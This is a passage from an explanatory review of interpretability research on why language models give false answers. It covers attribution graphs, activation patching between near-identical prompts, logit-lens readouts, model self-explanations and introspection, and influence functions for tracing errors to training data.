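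Error nodes can also hide the important steps. When the model refused a request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the features that led to the refusal had come from.

The replacement model may also work differently from the original even where both give the same output. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in both models and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew with each layer. The graphs did better at ranking effects. Their estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

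The procedure guarantees some of the results that appear to confirm the graph. When researchers change a feature over a range of layers, they hold the activations in that range at the altered values, so direct effects there must agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the eventual refusal in the Karpathy case.

The work is also slow. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the labelling and grouping of features. The labels were useful on some graphs but too coarse to capture the known steps in arithmetic. The procedure also ignores each feature's layer, its position in the prompt and its connections to other features. Those details would matter for a case like Karpathy's, where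 the explanation depends on which features suppress which others.

### Replications in other models

Several groups have rebuilt the method for open models. In a joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues write that these versions reproduced many of the original findings in small models such as Gemma 2 2B. The graphs generally made sense, but some parts were uninterpretable or missing, and error nodes often blocked the important paths. By August 2025, users of a public website had generated more than 7,000 graphs.

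Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested circuit tracing on a task that researchers already partly understood. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number greater than 11. Earlier work had identified neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt. Goodfire's transcoder also found features that promote large numbers, but some depended little on the starting year. One could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Goodfire regards the replication as successful but notes that the method may divide a computation differently from the model.

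These replications support the method in general more than they support the account of the Karpathy answer. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides evidence closer to that case, from four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. Brzezinka asked each model about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Before the model had written anything, probes on its activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.99 to 1.00). Other measures separated famous names from obscure real ones nearly as well, so the models were not merely detecting invented names.

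The models still almost never declined to answer. Among 2,520 answers about athletes, there were two refusals, both from the largest model, and one hedged reply. A signal for unfamiliar names is therefore not enough to make a model decline. The default that Lindsey and colleagues describe may depend on post-training that these models did not receive, or that their developers emphasized less.

Recognising a name also did not reliably indicate that a model knew the facts about the person. All four models distinguished famous athletes from invented ones, but under strict grading the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for 19. More lenient grading, which ignored harmless omissions and cut-off sentences but still counted significant invented achievements as errors, raised these numbers to 6 and 33. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly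 recognised Karpathy's name but made false statements about him.

A good explanation of a false answer should also help to predict when the answer would change. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read a model's activations help AI agents predict how edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Attribution graphs might be more useful because they also trace the connections between features, but researchers would have to show that with the same kind of test.

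## Comparing a successful and a failing wording inside the model

An attribution graph describes one run of a model, but the single-case question requires comparing two runs, one that gave a right answer and one that gave a false one. Activation patching compares them by copying activations from one run into the other and checking whether the answer changes.

Researchers have seldom used it to study rewording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), which applies the method to rephrased political statements, describes earlier findings on paraphrases as "largely behavioral". For factual questions, the closest evidence is in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026). It studied eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on 500 questions from PopQA, a test of facts about subjects such as people, books and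 places.

### How activation patching works

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the method with two landmarks. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run changes "Rome" to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce "Paris" there.

For the Fidelio pair, the experiment needs three runs:

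1. Run the model on the plain question, which it answers with "Beethoven", and store the activations. This is the donor run.
2. Run it on the form, which it answers with "Mozart", and record the logits.
3. Run the form again, but at one layer and one token replace the activation with the stored one. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

If the third run produces "Beethoven", the copied activation carried enough information to correct the answer. The investigator can repeat the third run at other layers and tokens. Copying in the other direction, from the form into the question, tests whether an activation from the failing run is enough to produce the error.

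A patch may bring the right answer closer without making it win, so experimenters also need a measure of degree. Ruscio and Thompson use the selection margin, which is the logit of the correct answer's first token minus the logit of its strongest rival:

$$M = z_a-\max_{v\neq a} z_v .$$

Here $a$ is the correct first token, and $v$ ranges over the other tokens that contain a letter or a digit. Among all tokens that contain a letter or a digit, the model picks the correct one when $M$ is positive. With the invented logits for Fidelio, the margin is 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0 after the question and 5.0 − 5.5 = −0.5 after the form. The margin is 1.5 lower after the form because the logit for "Beethoven" is 1.0 lower and the logit for "Mozart" is 0.5 higher.

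The effect of a patch can then be written as a share of that difference:

$$R=\frac{M_{\text{patched}}-M_{\text{form}}}{M_{\text{question}}-M_{\text{form}}}.$$

If a patch raises Beethoven's logit to 5.6 and lowers Mozart's to 5.3, the margin becomes 0.3 and the recovery is 0.8/1.5, or 53%. "Beethoven" now scores higher than "Mozart", although the patch has restored only about half of the difference in margin between the runs.

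### Controls and pitfalls

*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (2026) lists controls for patching experiments in which a model solves a problem in one wording but not in another. The table adapts three of them to Fidelio and adds a control that Ruscio and Thompson used for the choice of layer.

| Control | What the experimenter copies into the form's run | What a large effect would mean |
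|---|---|---|
| Self-patch | The form's own activations | The patching program has a fault |
| Different fact | Activations from a successful question about another opera | Activations from any successful run would help |
| Unrelated tokens | Donor activations at tokens that should not matter | Overwriting any part of the prompt would help |
| Random layer | The same donor's activations at another layer | The layer under study is not special |

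*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) warns that a donor prompt about a different person adds noise, because the two people differ in more than the fact under study. A near-identical pair avoids this, since both prompts concern the same fact. But two formats rarely have the same number of tokens, so most positions in one have no exact counterpart in the other. Ruscio and Thompson patch only the last token, where the model is about to answer.

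A patch can also put the model into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Such a state may activate pathways that normal runs never use, and these can produce the answer the experimenter hoped for.

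A patch can also produce a false positive by removing a problem that a later step would otherwise have to solve. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes this for prompts whose worked examples contradict each other. Overwriting the components that register the conflict improves the answer, but different components failed to resolve it.

The recovery score is misleading when the two runs have nearly equal margins, because its denominator is then close to zero. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats its analysis without pairs whose margins differ by less than 0.10 logits.

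### Answers that are readable but not chosen

Before comparing wordings, Ruscio and Thompson checked whether the right answer was detectable inside the model when it failed. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into logits to states from earlier layers. They took these states at the last token, from layers between 40% and 90% of the way through the model.

A failure counted as readable if the right token's best score over those layers beat the best score of every decoy. The decoys were the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same kind of question. For Fidelio, they might come from the names of other composers. In a readable failure, the right answer scores higher than these alternatives partway through the model, but another token scores highest at the end.

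Since the logit lens can be inaccurate at intermediate layers, they also used two other readers. The tuned reader first applies a learned correction that makes each layer's state resemble the final layer's. The trained probe learns to distinguish right answers from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe with a randomly chosen candidate marked as right.

| Reader | Readable share of failures, eight models | Readable failures in Llama 3.1 8B, out of 358 |
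|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23% to 42% | 129 |
| Tuned reader | 33% to 43% | 152 |
| Trained probe | 27% to 31% | 108 |
| All three together | 10% to 16% | 48 |
| Control probe | 10% to 15% | 45 |

The control's rate is close to one in nine, the rate expected from guessing among a right answer and eight decoys, so the readers detect something real. But they often disagree about which failures are readable. Depending on the model, the logit lens and the tuned reader both flagged only 36% to 59% of the failures that at least one of them flagged. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three readers flagged 48 of the same failures. That is far below full agreement but well above the 17 or so expected by chance from three unrelated readers with these rates. Two investigators using different readers could reach opposite conclusions about whether "Beethoven" was readable after the form.

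The model may not use an answer that is readable at one of its layers. Lincroft and colleagues point out that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, and that later layers may overwrite it. Ruscio and Thompson tested whether later layers use this information by removing the right answer's direction from the state at the layer where it was most readable. The final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random direction changed it by less than 0.1, so later layers do seem to use the information. The result is provisional because the analysis matched records by question text and may have mixed up some that had the same text.

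Ruscio and Thompson found that raising the right token's logit at the last step corrected readable failures less often than unreadable ones, although one might expect readable failures to be near misses. Among failures with similar margins, the edit corrected a smaller share of the readable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The gap was statistically clear in five of the models.

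### Whether common words win by default

The selection margin can also be used to test whether "Mozart" wins because the name is so common. Ruscio and Thompson split each margin into a baseline, calculated from the average final state across all prompts, and a part specific to the prompt. Suppose the average state gives "Beethoven" a logit of 3.0 and "Mozart" 4.2, so the baseline margin is −1.2. The form's margin of −0.5 then consists of −1.2 from the baseline and +0.7 from the prompt. For the question, the prompt contributes +2.2, which is enough to overcome the baseline.

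In 67% to 82% of failures, the baseline favoured the token that the model wrongly chose. Tokens frequent in ordinary text tended to have higher baseline logits, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.57. However, removing the direction associated with frequency from the final state corrected the first token in only 2% to 5% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2% for a random direction.

The baseline also cannot explain why two nearly identical wordings give different results. If both have the same right answer and the same strongest rival, the baseline margin is −1.2 for both. The whole difference comes from the wording, which adds 0.7 to the margin for the form and 2.2 for the question.

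### Moving a successful state into a failing run

Ruscio and Thompson then looked for near-identical pairs. They put each question in four formats:

- an instruction to give a short factual answer, then the question and the answer space, labelled "Question" and "Answer"
- the labels "Q" and "A", with no instruction
- the bare question, followed by the label "Answer"
- the bare question, followed on the same line by "The answer is"

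Each prompt also contained three worked examples in the matching format. Each pair had one format that led to the correct full answer and one in which the wrong first token had the highest logit. The search found 18 to 45 pairs per model, or about 4% to 9% of the questions.

For each pair, they took the state at the last token of the successful prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers, and copied it into the run on the failing prompt. The remaining layers then ran normally. They also tried copying only what the MLP layers, or only what the attention layers, added in that last quarter. Each table cell gives the share of failing prompts for which the right first token scored highest, first with a donor (the prompt copied from) about the same fact, then with a donor about a different fact.

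| Model | Pairs | Whole state | MLP outputs only | Attention outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 89%, 2% | 64%, 9% | 24%, 22% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28 | 75%, 0% | 50%, 4% | 46%, 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31 | 84%, 0% | 61%, 10% | 35%, 35% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 22 | 86%, 0% | 59%, 5% | 32%, 23% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 | 56%, 6% | 56%, 0% | 56%, 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 25 | 80%, 12% | 84%, 0% | 64%, 0% |
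| Qwen2.5 7B | 20 | 80%, 0% | 90%, 0% | 45%, 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 34 | 68%, 0% | 62%, 6% | 35%, 32% |

In total, copying the whole state corrected the first token in about 175 of 223 cases when the state came from a prompt about the same fact, and in about 5 when it came from a prompt about a different fact. The difference was statistically significant in every model except Qwen2.5 3B, which had the fewest pairs. Results were similar in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where copying corrected the first token in 67% to 90% of cases for the same fact and 0% to 23% for a different one.

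Of the experiments on false answers described so far, this one comes closest to the single-case question, because each transfer tests one particular error in a near-identical pair. If the transfer worked for Fidelio, an investigator could conclude that the state from three quarters of the way through the question's run was enough to make the model start its answer with "Beethoven", even though the prompt was still the form.

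This conclusion is limited because the successful run may already have computed the answer "Beethoven" by that depth, in which case the transfer only copies the answer. The different-fact control doesn't exclude this, because a donor state from a question about *Carmen* would copy in "Bizet", which would also count as a failure. The control does exclude the possibility that the transfer carries a general signal for answering correctly, since that would help with any question.

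Even with the state pasted in, the right token scored lower than a wrong one in 11% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. The last quarter of the layers could still use information from the earlier tokens of the failing prompt, which may have brought back the error.

A further control would use a donor that involves the same fact but also fails, such as a second format that gets Fidelio wrong. If its state corrected the form as often as the successful donor's did, the right and wrong answers on the form might be so nearly tied that many disturbances would change the output.

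### Where the difference arises, and why the format matters

The transfers do not show where in the model the two runs diverge. Copying the outputs of a band of middle layers corrected the first token in 39% to 74% of cases, and copying an early band did so in 21% to 45%. Ruscio and Thompson also compared the layer where the right answer was most readable with a random layer from the same range. The most readable layer did up to 22 points better, but the difference was not significant in any model after correction for multiple comparisons.

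Patches can work at many layers because information in the residual stream stays available to later layers. A successful patch shows that the information was present at the patched layer, but not that the layer produced it.

Same-fact MLP outputs did significantly better than different-fact ones in all eight models, while attention outputs did so in only two. Ruscio and Thompson did not test the difference between the two effects, so they note that these results don't establish that MLP layers matter more than attention layers.

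The transfers also do not show which feature of the format caused the failure. The four formats differ in their labels, their line breaks, the presence of an instruction and the layout of the worked examples. An investigator could change one of these at a time until the answer flips, then patch at the tokens that changed and follow the effect through the layers. This would still not explain why training had made the model sensitive to, say, a missing question mark.

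### From the first token to the full answer

Ruscio and Thompson measured only the first token in the transfers. They examined the complete answer in a different experiment, in which they edited the final state directly. They raised the component that supports the right first token to its median level in the model's successful answers. This made the right token the most likely one in 83% to 92% of all failures, compared with less than 1% for a random change of the same size.

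The edit requires the experimenter to know the right answer, and raising a token's score can be expected to make it win. The result of editing the rival is more informative: setting its support to the median level among successes corrected only 3% to 8% of failures. So at the last step, most of these failures involve weak support for the right answer rather than an unusually strong rival. In the smallest Qwen3 model, however, raising the right token's support corrected only 47% of failures. The directions of different tokens overlap, so the edit can also raise the rival's support.

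After the edit, the models gave a correct full answer in only 31% to 38% of the failures. An answer can start correctly and still end up wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model answers Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith.

They examined nine instruction-tuned models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the model had given a total probability of at least 0.2 to tokens that could begin the right answer, and this share rose with model size. About 80% of these answers began with such a token and went wrong later. These cases do not all show that the model had the right answer, because the probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith even if the model was going to write Adam Levine.

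Their work also shows a weakness of the selection margin, which compares single tokens. When the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave a total probability of 0.50 to tokens that could begin it, mainly "Saint", "St" and "C". None of these had more than 0.24, so the token "Mos" ranked first with 0.31. A change of format might correct such an error by concentrating the probability on one of the right tokens, without making the right answer more probable overall.

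Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the correct first token as text and let the model continue. Their paper, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, has the same main title as Ruscio and Thompson's. Across 16 models, this method corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. It corrected about two thirds of the errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand.

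A correct first token also gives a hint, just as someone told that an Olympic host city begins with P may guess Paris without knowing the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore gave four models both the correct start and a wrong start of the same type, each about equally probable beforehand. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. So the hint doesn't fully explain the effect, but the models distinguish correct starts from wrong ones only weakly.

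### A corrected error and a doubtful null result

Ruscio and Thompson's current figures replace earlier ones affected by a programming error. The software library had already normalised the final state, or rescaled its numbers to a standard range, and their program normalised it again. The top token in the resulting logits matched the actual model's only 16% to 88% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction.

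In the earlier version, Ruscio and Thompson concluded that raising support for the right answer almost never worked in Qwen2.5 3B, and they divided models into two kinds on that basis. In the new version, which also uses different prompts, the edit works in 91% of that model's failures, and they have withdrawn the division. They have also withdrawn their claim that the difference between wordings comes from the late layers. They had estimated the effects of patches by adding up contributions, but when they ran the network with the patches in place, middle layers worked as well.

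In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) reports a failure to localise. Marín wrote 300 questions and appended either a correct or an incorrect one-token answer to each, so the model did not generate the wrong answers itself. Marín then copied the residual stream from the correct run into the incorrect run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the correct token's logit recovered.

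No layer consistently restored the correct token in the two models that Marín considers interpretable. In LLaMA-2 13B, the average recovery was about zero. In Mistral 7B, it was 0.32 on one type of question, with a standard deviation of 0.96, and there was no such effect on the other types. Marín concludes that the process may be spread over many layers, or may have a specific location that patching one layer at a time fails to detect.

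A third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, recovered fully at every layer, and Marín excluded this result, attributing it to a faulty patch. But the experiment, as Marín describes it, should produce full recovery. The two runs contain the same tokens up to the forced answer, and a token's state never depends on later tokens, so the runs differ only at the forced answer. Replacing the whole state there should reproduce the correct run from any layer. Some of StableLM's averages were above 1, which suggests a fault, but near-zero recovery in the other two models is at least as puzzling. It might mean that the patch missed the token that differed. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that factual errors have no single location.

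### Other patching studies of errors

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, identified two ways factual recall can fail. Either the lower MLP layers supply too little information about the subject, or they supply enough but the upper attention layers fail to select the right answer. An error counted as a selection failure if the right answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in the output of at least one MLP layer. By this test, selection failures made up 78% of the errors in Llama 2 7B, 70% in Pythia and 33% in GPT-J.

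They had no successful wording to use as a donor, so they made one by adding random noise to the subject's name and keeping only the noise that made the model prefer the right answer. On average, patching from these runs supported the division into two causes. But noise that happens to correct an answer isn't a normal prompt, and the patch may show how the noise worked rather than what had gone wrong. A successful wording is a better donor because it is a normal prompt. In Yu and Cao's terms, the error on the Fidelio form looks like a selection failure.

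Patching from a successful run can also reduce accuracy. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studied problems that a model solved on some attempts but not on others. Copying states from a correct chain of reasoning into another attempt destroyed accuracy. Two chains of reasoning may be at different steps at the same position in the text, so they are much harder to align than two short questions.

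*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) patched individual attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, in models that process both images and text. It studied errors that occurred when the text of a prompt wrongly implied that an object was in the picture. Some heads pushed the model towards the false answer and others pushed against it, so patching a whole layer could hide two opposing effects.

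The most complete trace from a changed word to a changed answer comes from a study of computer code. Abdelsalam and colleagues wrote 45 short Python programs, each with variants that differed in one or two places, such as "odd" for "even" in a comment. Four models predicted each program's output. A misleading comment or an altered line of code lowered their accuracy by 40 percentage points on average. Because each change kept the number of tokens the same, the researchers could patch every position from the change onwards.

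Patches at the changed word worked best around layer 2 and recovered about 100% of the difference. Patches at the last token did equally well around layers 23 to 26, close to the end. Both results are expected, because replacing the changed word's state early on is almost the same as changing the word, and the last token's final state determines the output. The informative patches were around layers 10 and 11, where a few other tokens carried the effect, typically one per run. Patching the best of them recovered about half of the difference. In one program, the effect of changing "even" to "odd" passed through the "0" in the line of code that tested whether a number was even.

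## Asking the model why, and searching its training data

Someone who can't inspect a model's activations can still ask the model why it gave a false answer. They can also search the training text, if they have it, for documents that made the model more likely to give that answer.

### Why a model's explanation may not match its computation

Suppose a user tells the model that Mozart did not compose Fidelio and asks why it named him. The model generates its explanation one token at a time, as it generated "Mozart". It might write that it confused two composers who both worked in Vienna. That explanation is plausible, but anyone who had read the conversation and knew a little about opera could have written it.

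While the model writes its explanation, its attention layers can draw on the activations from its earlier answer, which may hold better information about why it gave that answer. But pretraining teaches the model to write the kinds of explanation that people write, and does not check them against those activations.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it did a simple sum did not match its attribution graph. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum as roughly 92 and another that used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

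They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever internal steps training produced. The schoolbook method is valid and gives the right answer, so a user could not have noticed from the conversation that the model had added differently.

### Six models explain their mistakes

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" and asked them to match each answer to a writer aged 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally and the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets, so stereotypes about age would lead to wrong matches. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the true ages and, whether or not the model's matches were correct, asked it what had led to its choices.

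The accuracy and confidence figures in the table come from sessions that gave the model no information about where the texts came from. Random matching would be right 33% of the time. The last column also covers two other versions of the task.

| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mention stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
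| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

The models' explanations attributed errors to the texts or the task in only 4 of the 603 sessions. DeepSeek V4's explanations mentioned stereotypes most often, but it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. Lee concludes that a model's skill at diagnosing its errors does not correspond to the quality of its judgement, and that these explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its answer.

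Claude Fable 5 had few mistakes to explain, so GPT-4o is a fairer comparison for DeepSeek. Both models gave the teenager's text to the 28-year-old in 25 of 42 sessions, yet GPT-4o almost never mentioned stereotypes. The difference may be largely stylistic, since DeepSeek also began 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. Lee's count of the stem "stereotyp-" would also miss the same idea expressed in other words.

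The study does not show that DeepSeek's explanations were false, because stereotypes may well have caused its errors. But any reader who knows the true ages could offer the same explanation. Lee's experiment also contains a less obvious cause of error, which would be a better test of a model's explanations. When the prompt said that the texts came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. An investigator could check whether its explanations of the extra errors mention that phrase, but Lee does not report such a check. The task also required the model to judge three short texts, not to recall facts.

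### Whether models can report their internal states

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the "privileged access hypothesis", the idea that a model, when asked in the right way, can use information about its own computation that outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour.

To test a model's report about itself, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) created known internal states by adding a pattern for some concept to a model's activations. For example, subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters gives a pattern for "all caps". With this pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred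 the concept.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models almost never reported a concept when there was none.

Lindsey also inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. But if Lindsey had also added a pattern for "bread" to the activations before that point, the model described the word as intentional. This suggests that a model's account of an earlier answer can depend on its earlier activations. It also shows that an experimenter can make that account false by changing those activations.

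Results depend on how researchers ask. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model could tell that an experimenter had injected a concept earlier. When simply asked, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% if a concept had been injected and 0.2% if not. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

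*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. Their answers about whether their computation had changed were no better than chance (AUC 0.5007). But the information was present in the activations, where linear probes detected the changes with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another. A model fine-tuned for the task reported the changes almost perfectly. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated lower confidence in it after a change. A model can therefore hold information about its own state without putting it into words.

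Researchers have also tested whether a model knows more about itself than other models know about it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. By contrast, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 study in which models judged their own sampling temperature no better than they judged that of other models. The review concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

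None of these experiments tests whether a model can identify the cause of its own false statement. An injected concept is strong and out of place, so a model might notice an anomaly without being able to trace its cause. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work reporting that models that detect an anomaly often make up the concept they name as its cause. To explain the Fidelio error, a model might have to report that the form gave too little support to "Beethoven", and these results give no evidence that models can do that.

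It is also difficult for the model to explain why two near-identical prompts got different answers, because it processed them in separate runs. Even a perfect report of its activations while answering the form would cover only that failed run, not the plain question. If a user put both prompts and both answers into one conversation and asked what made the difference, the model would be processing a third prompt, without the activations from either original run.

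### Asking what would change the answer

A user can instead ask the model which edit to the prompt would change its answer, and then test the edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. Each model labelled a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. It then edited the text as little as possible to reverse its own label, and labelled the edited text. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

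When Kalyvas and colleagues had the models identify the key evidence before editing, the edits more closely matched human judgements of what was relevant. But these edits reversed the model's label less often, so the more convincing explanations were less accurate.

An edit that works may also be much larger than necessary. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), the models' edits usually changed the answer but were far from the smallest that would have. For the Fidelio form, a model might suggest adding a paragraph about Beethoven when a question mark would have been enough. An investigator can still test the suggestion by running the edited prompt, whether or not the model has any insight into its own computation.

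### Searching the training data for matching text

The simplest way to search training data is to look for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds passages in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so the tool can look up a passage much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. It keeps long matches made of uncommon words and shows up to ten documents for each. A search takes about 4.5 seconds.

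Searching the training data can reveal where a claim appeared and whether the source was reliable. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. A one-word answer such as "Mozart" would match a huge number of documents, most of them unrelated to Fidelio.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched pretraining text for the sources of several kinds of false answer:

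| False answer | What they found in the text |
|---|---|
| Names of software packages that do not exist | 38% to 72% of the names, depending on the model |
| Wrong colleges for US senators | Often the correct college, in the text for Llama models |
| Meetings between historical figures whose lives did not overlap | The two names rarely appeared in the same document |

Some of the "nonexistent" packages were private to someone's project or had since gone out of use, so the model may have repeated real text in the wrong setting. The senator example shows that a model can give a false answer even when the right one is in its training text. Only OLMo's training data was public, so for the other models Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections that those models may have learned from. They call for experiments on whether particular documents cause particular errors, which a text search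 cannot show.

### Influence functions

To test whether a document contributed to an answer, a researcher could retrain the model without it and see whether the answer changed. Doing this for billions of documents is impossible. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the basic formula:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*,z).$$

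Here $z$ is a training document, $z'$ is the prompt with the answer under study, such as the Fidelio form followed by "Mozart", and $\theta^*$ is the set of trained parameters. The loss $L$ is low when the model gives a text a high probability, and its gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. The Hessian $H$ measures how sharply the average training loss curves around $\theta^*$. A positive score means removing the document would make "Mozart" less probable.

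Suppose a model has only two parameters, the gradient for the answer is (2, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first parameter and 1 for the second. A document with gradient (4, 1) scores 2×4/4 + 1×1/1 = 3, so it supports the answer. A document with gradient (4, −3) scores 2×4/4 − 1×3/1 = −1, so it works against the answer. Without dividing by the curvature, the scores would be 9 and 5, and both documents would seem to support the answer. Curvature matters because the rest of the training data constrain the first parameter more than the second, so removing one document moves it less.

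The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. It can also miss documents that act as a group. If ten web pages repeat the same error, removing one may change nothing because the other nine remain.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that change the output

In an early large-scale test, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) showed that the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the output. They gave an 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a single text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Sentences that stated the fact raised it by 0.52 percentage points on average, while those chosen by their influence method raised it by 0.90.

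They also traced 1,592 of the model's wrong answers. For 28.5%, they found a passage that supported the answer, but many of these answers were not really false. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of "Présent", one highly ranked passage repeated a notice that a web page was available in English.

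Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence scores against retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, then studied the facts that only the models trained with those sentences had learned. Among the ten sentences with the highest scores for each fact, at most 35% mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France, and at most 26% did for models trained on Wikipedia. With one of the three methods they tested, 66% of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one part.

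Those other sentences may not all be mistakes, because a model can partly learn a fact from text that never states it. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts its training text supported. A model retrained without the sentences that named both parts of these facts, and without many that named only one, still got about 400 right. But it was choosing from a list of answers, which makes a guess more likely to be right.

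*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also found that removing the sentences that name both parts of a fact is not enough to make a model forget it. Removing every sentence about the fact's subject was more effective. Retraining experiments in *Rewriting History* (2025) likewise suggest that other documents contribute. A false answer may therefore come from many documents that each made it slightly more probable, rather than from a single source.

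### What tracing costs

Influence functions remain impractical for the full training data of the largest models. Chang and colleagues needed 87 terabytes to store compressed gradients for 365 million passages. *LoRIF* (2026) reduces the storage and reports the first reusable influence-based tracing for a model with 70 billion parameters. That tracing covers 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, whereas OLMo 2's training data contain more than 800 times as many documents. *dattri-LLM* (2026) handles models with up to 110 billion parameters, but its tests traced only 512 training sequences per run.

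Outsiders also cannot use either method on a model whose training data are private.

### Why the training data alone cannot explain the contrast

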